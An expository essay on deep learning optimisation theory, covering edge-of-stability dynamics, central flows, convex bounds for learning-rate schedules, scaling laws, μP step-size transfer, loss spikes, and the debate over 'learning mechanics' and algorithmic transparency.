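A convergence theorem covers every dataset and starting point in its class, including any that someone could design to make training slow, so its guarantees are conservative. Mu and Klabjan's theorem, for example, prescribes steps millions of times smaller than those that usually work.

An average-case law describes what typically happens and how accurate that description is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should look for such laws and compares them to the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$. Physicists derive that law by assuming infinitely many particles, yet it describes real gases well. It doesn't strictly rule out all the air in a room gathering in one corner, but that is too unlikely to matter in practice.

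A theorem doesn't apply if one of its assumptions is false, which a developer can sometimes check beforehand. An empirical law can turn out to be wrong in a new case, so its value depends on how widely researchers have tested it and whether they know where it fails.

### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, GD diverges if the step size $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. The curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move. The sharpness is the largest curvature at the current weights, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. One possible explanation for successful training is that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ throughout.

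Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually doesn't stay below the threshold of 2 divided by the step size. In one experiment, they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch GD. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost continually until the network was 99% accurate, which they call progressive sharpening. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. GD then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, farther each time, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps.

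On a quadratic loss, the jumps would have kept growing. Here the sharpness settled at about 200 or slightly above, and the loss still fell over the long run, though it often rose from one step to the next. The same thing happened across many architectures and step sizes. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold.

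A developer could avoid this regime by using small enough steps, but training would take many more of them. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a standard image network called VGG rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 on CIFAR-10. Staying below the threshold would therefore require a step size under 0.0009. Even the small tanh network, trained with a different loss, needed 3,700 steps at a step size that stayed below the threshold, compared with 1,000 at a larger one.

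These results show that the descent lemma doesn't explain why GD works at the step sizes people use. They don't contradict the lemma, because it assumes steps that are small enough for the curvature.

The law has known exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. Wider networks sharpen less, which fits the theory of the lazy regime, where the curvature hardly changes. Momentum, a variant of GD that carries over part of the previous step, raises the threshold by a known factor. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, although the step size and batch size strongly influence it.

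### How oscillation reduces sharpness

A loss with two parameters shows why GD can survive above the threshold:

$$L(x,y)=\frac{1}{2}yx^2-\frac{1}{2}y$$

Here $x$ is the position across a valley and $y$ is the curvature of its walls. Along the valley floor, at $x=0$, the loss falls as $y$ grows, so going downhill makes the valley steeper. With a step size of 0.1, GD gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-0.1\,y_t)\,x_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.05\,(1-x_t^2)$$

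The threshold for $y$ is 20. Suppose $y$ has reached 21 and $x$ is 0.1. The next step multiplies $x$ by −1.1, so GD lands on the opposite wall, slightly higher up. While $x$ is small, $y$ keeps rising by about 0.05 per step and the jumps keep growing. Once they take $x$ beyond 1 or −1, $y$ starts to fall, and at $x=2$ it falls by 0.15 per step. After $y$ drops below 20, the jumps shrink again.

In general, suppose GD is at a distance $x$ from its average path $\bar w$, along the steepest direction $u$. If $S$ is the sharpness, then

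$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\frac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The second term produces the jumps, and it averages out because $x$ keeps changing sign. The third term accumulates because $x^2$ is never negative. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and it grows quickly with the size of the jumps. The usual analysis of GD leaves this term out because it stops at second derivatives.

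### Central flows

Following the jumps in detail is difficult, especially when GD oscillates in several directions at once, which can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, showed that the average path is much easier to predict. When one direction oscillates, they model the path by

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

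where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. They don't derive $\sigma^2$ from the individual jumps. They observe that the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ and ask which value would keep it there:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S(w)\cdot(-\nabla L(w))}{\|\nabla S(w)\|^2}$$

For the valley, this gives $\sigma^2=1$, which we can check directly, because $y$ stays constant on average only if $x^2$ averages 1. A more general version of the flow covers any number of oscillating directions. When no direction oscillates, it reduces to gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps.

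They tested the flows on six architectures. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other three, including a transformer, learned to sort sequences. When started from the same weights, the central flow stayed close to the real optimiser in most settings, while gradient flow followed a different path. The central flow predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, and usually the network's outputs as well.

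Researchers can also use the flows to test what would happen if part of the mechanism were missing. When Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the central flow of RMSProp, which adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. So RMSProp seems to be fast partly because its oscillations steer it to regions where it can take larger steps, whereas researchers often assume that it only adapts to the curvature it encounters.

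This is much more than curve fitting, and it answers part of Lipton's first complaint. But it is a poor forecasting tool. Computing a central flow requires the starting weights and the training data, and it takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The published flows also cover only full-batch training without momentum, whereas developers mostly train on random batches, often with Adam.

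Two papers from 2026 address weak points in the theory. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* notes that the original argument left several steps informal, including what "average" means, and derives the flow by a perturbation method. The usual shortcut of letting the step size shrink to zero doesn't work here, because the threshold $2/\eta$ then becomes too large for the sharpness to reach and the oscillations never start. *Edge Flow* models the size of the oscillations with a separate equation instead of setting it by the balance condition. The sharpness then overshoots $2/\eta$ before settling, as it does in real training, while the central flow holds it exactly at the threshold. In a test on a convolutional network, both flows closely matched GD, so the simpler model may be good enough for most purposes.

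### Convex theory and step-size schedules

Developers rarely keep the step size constant. In a cosine schedule, it falls along half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of training and then lowers it to zero in a final phase called the cooldown. The loss usually drops sharply once the cooldown begins.

The temperature forecaster behaves similarly. SGD with a constant step size brings the forecast close to the right value, but the forecast keeps fluctuating until smaller steps let it settle.

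Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared real loss curves with a bound for SGD on convex losses that need not be smooth. The bound depends on the schedule, the distance $D$ from the starting weights to the solution, and a limit $G$ on the length of the gradients. With the best constant step size, the expected gap between the final loss and its minimum after $T$ steps is at most

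$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}}\qquad\text{where}\qquad H_{T-1}=1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac{1}{T-1}$$

The sum $H_{T-1}$ grows like the logarithm of $T$, but a cooldown over a fixed fraction of training removes this growth. For a run of 1,000 steps, their formula gives a bound about 9% lower with a cooldown over the last fifth of training than with a constant step size. For a run of a million steps, the bound is about 32% lower.

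They set $D$ and $G$ to 1, so they didn't fit the bound to any network. The bound's shape still closely matched the loss curves of a language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. The theory also implies that the best peak step size for a cosine schedule is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay, and that the best step size halves when training lasts four times as long. Both predictions agree with earlier experiments.

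Many convergence theorems bound the best loss reached at any point during training. Such a bound didn't resemble the real curves, so Schaipp and colleagues needed one for the loss at the final step. The drop also disappeared from the bound when they assumed that the gradients shrink to zero during training.

The convex theorem still doesn't guarantee this behavior for language models. Their losses aren't convex, and the theorem covers SGD, while developers had trained the model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The agreement might also have a different cause, since other researchers attribute the drop to the shape of the loss surface. But the theory was useful in practice. Schaipp and colleagues used it to choose step sizes for continuing the training of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, and the models did noticeably better than with the original step size.

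### Scaling laws

The most widely used predictions in deep learning concern the loss on new data. Within a family of similar networks, this loss falls as a power of the computing effort $C$:

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, so a developer can train small models, draw the line and extend it. If the loss is 4.0 with one unit of computing and 3.6 with ten, the law predicts 3.24 with a hundred and 2.92 with a thousand. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of parameters.

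Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why the loss follows power laws or what determines the exponent $\alpha$. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the structure of the data, and one from 2026 makes some progress towards predicting exponents, but no theory predicts them reliably in realistic settings. Developers have to measure $\alpha$, so they can't use the law to predict how a network will do on a new kind of data before they have trained anything on it. The line also can't continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable, which keeps the loss above zero.

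A scaling law predicts the average loss over many examples, which may hide large differences between models. In the addition experiments described earlier, the random seed could determine whether a model seemed to have learned to add at all. A developer might forecast the loss of next year's model to within a few per cent and still not know what the model will be able to do.

### Transferring step sizes to larger models

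Finding a good step size by trial and error is affordable for a small model but not for the largest ones. The best step size often changes with width, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an output is the sum of $m$ hidden units $h_j$, each multiplied by a weight $a_j$. If the error is 1, a gradient step changes each weight by $-\eta h_j$, so the output changes by

$$-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j^2$$

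If the units have values around 1, this is about $-\eta m$. Doubling the width doubles the effect of every step, so the step size for these weights should halve. If 0.01 works at a width of 256, we should try about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192.

Doing this for every layer gives a set of rules for how the step sizes and starting weights should change with width. Greg Yang and colleagues showed that under any workable set of rules, the hidden features of a very wide network either stay frozen, as in the lazy regime, or continue to change during training. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the set of rules that keeps them changing.

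In a 2022 experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, transformers of different widths learned to predict text from Wikipedia. The best step size fell as the networks got wider under the standard rules but stayed nearly the same under μP, so a developer using μP could find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

The theory behind μP concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the best step size depends on a few properties of the network that stabilise quickly as width increases. Other researchers have extended the approach to depth, and similar rules exist for batch size. With SGD, the step size should grow roughly in proportion to the batch size, while with adaptive optimisers such as Adam it should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

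### Loss spikes and failed runs

Average-case laws are least reliable when training goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that central flows become less accurate as the step size increases. With very large steps, GD sometimes diverged midway through a run that had started stably. The central flow never diverged, so a developer who relied on it would get no warning of these failures. Extreme spikes could also push the real path away from the predicted one.

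Large spikes were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the researchers couldn't explain why. This is a drawback because language models normally train with cross-entropy. The flows also did worse on networks with ReLU and other components whose slope changes abruptly.

Failures like this also happen in ordinary settings. The loss jumped suddenly in two of the ten runs of van der Wal and colleagues' largest language model, and a law for the typical run would have given the same forecast for all ten. The usual response to a spike is to go back to a saved copy of the weights and continue with smaller steps or different batches. This can rescue an expensive run, but a person or program has to monitor it. For the automatic retraining that Lipton had in mind, a method that works eight times out of ten is much worse than one that provably works every time.

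### The dispute over learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors, who include Jeremy Cohen, believe that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would predict broad features of training, such as the loss and the sharpness, without tracking every weight, much as the gas law predicts pressure without tracking every molecule. They point to laws, rules for choosing step sizes, simplified models that mathematicians can solve exactly, the theory of infinitely wide networks, and similarities between networks with different designs. They hope the theory will eventually reduce trial and error, help developers design datasets and put AI safety research on firmer foundations.

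One objection to learning mechanics is that it has had little practical effect. Developers were using Adam, cosine schedules and cooldowns before anyone could explain why they worked. Scaling laws are useful, but they came from measurements and still lack an explanation. Step-size transfer is the best example of theory helping practice, and even there a calculation as simple as the one for $m$ hidden units gives much of the answer.

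Simon and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and they expect a full account of large language models to take considerable time. They reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, and cite step-size transfer, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. This seems right. A simple calculation that works is still a theory, and arguably a better one than a complicated calculation that gives the same answer. But a few useful partial theories don't show that a general theory is coming.

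Researchers have been looking for a theory of deep learning for decades, which might suggest that there isn't one to find. The paper responds that deep learning's practical success is recent, experiments now give quick feedback, people from many other fields have joined the search, and major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they would apply equally to a search that was going to fail.

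A more serious limitation is that learning mechanics doesn't aim to explain what a particular network has learned. A theory of loss curves could be perfectly accurate and still not distinguish between McCoy's copies of BERT, which had similar test scores but behaved very differently on harder questions. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and calculations inside a trained network. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour and goals to psychology. They consider all three necessary, and think learning mechanics can help mechanistic interpretability by explaining how the mechanisms form during training.

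Some critics think that what's missing is a theory of data. The random-label experiments support this view, because the same network and algorithm generalised well when trained on true labels and not at all when trained on random ones. Simon and colleagues agree that we need a theory of data, but say we also need to know how a network learns from the data.

The last objection they consider is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They think progress is more likely to come from people working with AI, and add that people need a theory they can follow to oversee these systems. The oversight point is persuasive, but it applies mainly to knowledge of what a model has learned and how it will behave, which learning mechanics leaves to other fields.

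Whether prediction counts as understanding depends on the kind of prediction. Central flows give a mechanism, so we can use them to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, halving the step size will typically make the sharpness settle at twice its old value, if it has room to rise. Being able to make such predictions is a reasonable standard for understanding an algorithm, and no one could offer that much in 2016. A scaling law on its own can predict reliably, but it doesn't give a mechanism. Neither provides the advance guarantee that Lipton, in his second complaint, said was missing.

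### Who needs algorithmic transparency

Lipton himself doubted that many people were asking for algorithmic transparency. In his 2015 essay for KDnuggets, he wrote that demands for interpretability generally come from outside the core machine-learning community, from people with a stake in how a model is used. They typically want to know what is happening in the model rather than how the training algorithm behaves.

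He gave the example of a patient who a model predicts will develop diabetes. A useful explanation might mention the patient's high sugar intake and body mass index, and the frequent exercise that slightly lowered the estimate. Neither a proof that training converged nor a law about sharpness provides this kind of information. Lipton also warned that such explanations can mislead. If a prediction depends on a million features, a sentence about the three with the largest effect may misrepresent how the model reached it.

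Only people who train models can use algorithmic transparency directly. They can use it to choose a step size, predict how long a run will take, or decide whether to repeat it with other seeds. Patients may benefit indirectly. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of diabetes rises after the hospital's monthly retraining, although nothing in their record has changed. If the model is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, trained to convergence with fixed settings, the cause must be the new training data. If it is a neural network, the cause could also be the random seed or the order in which a graphics processor added numbers.
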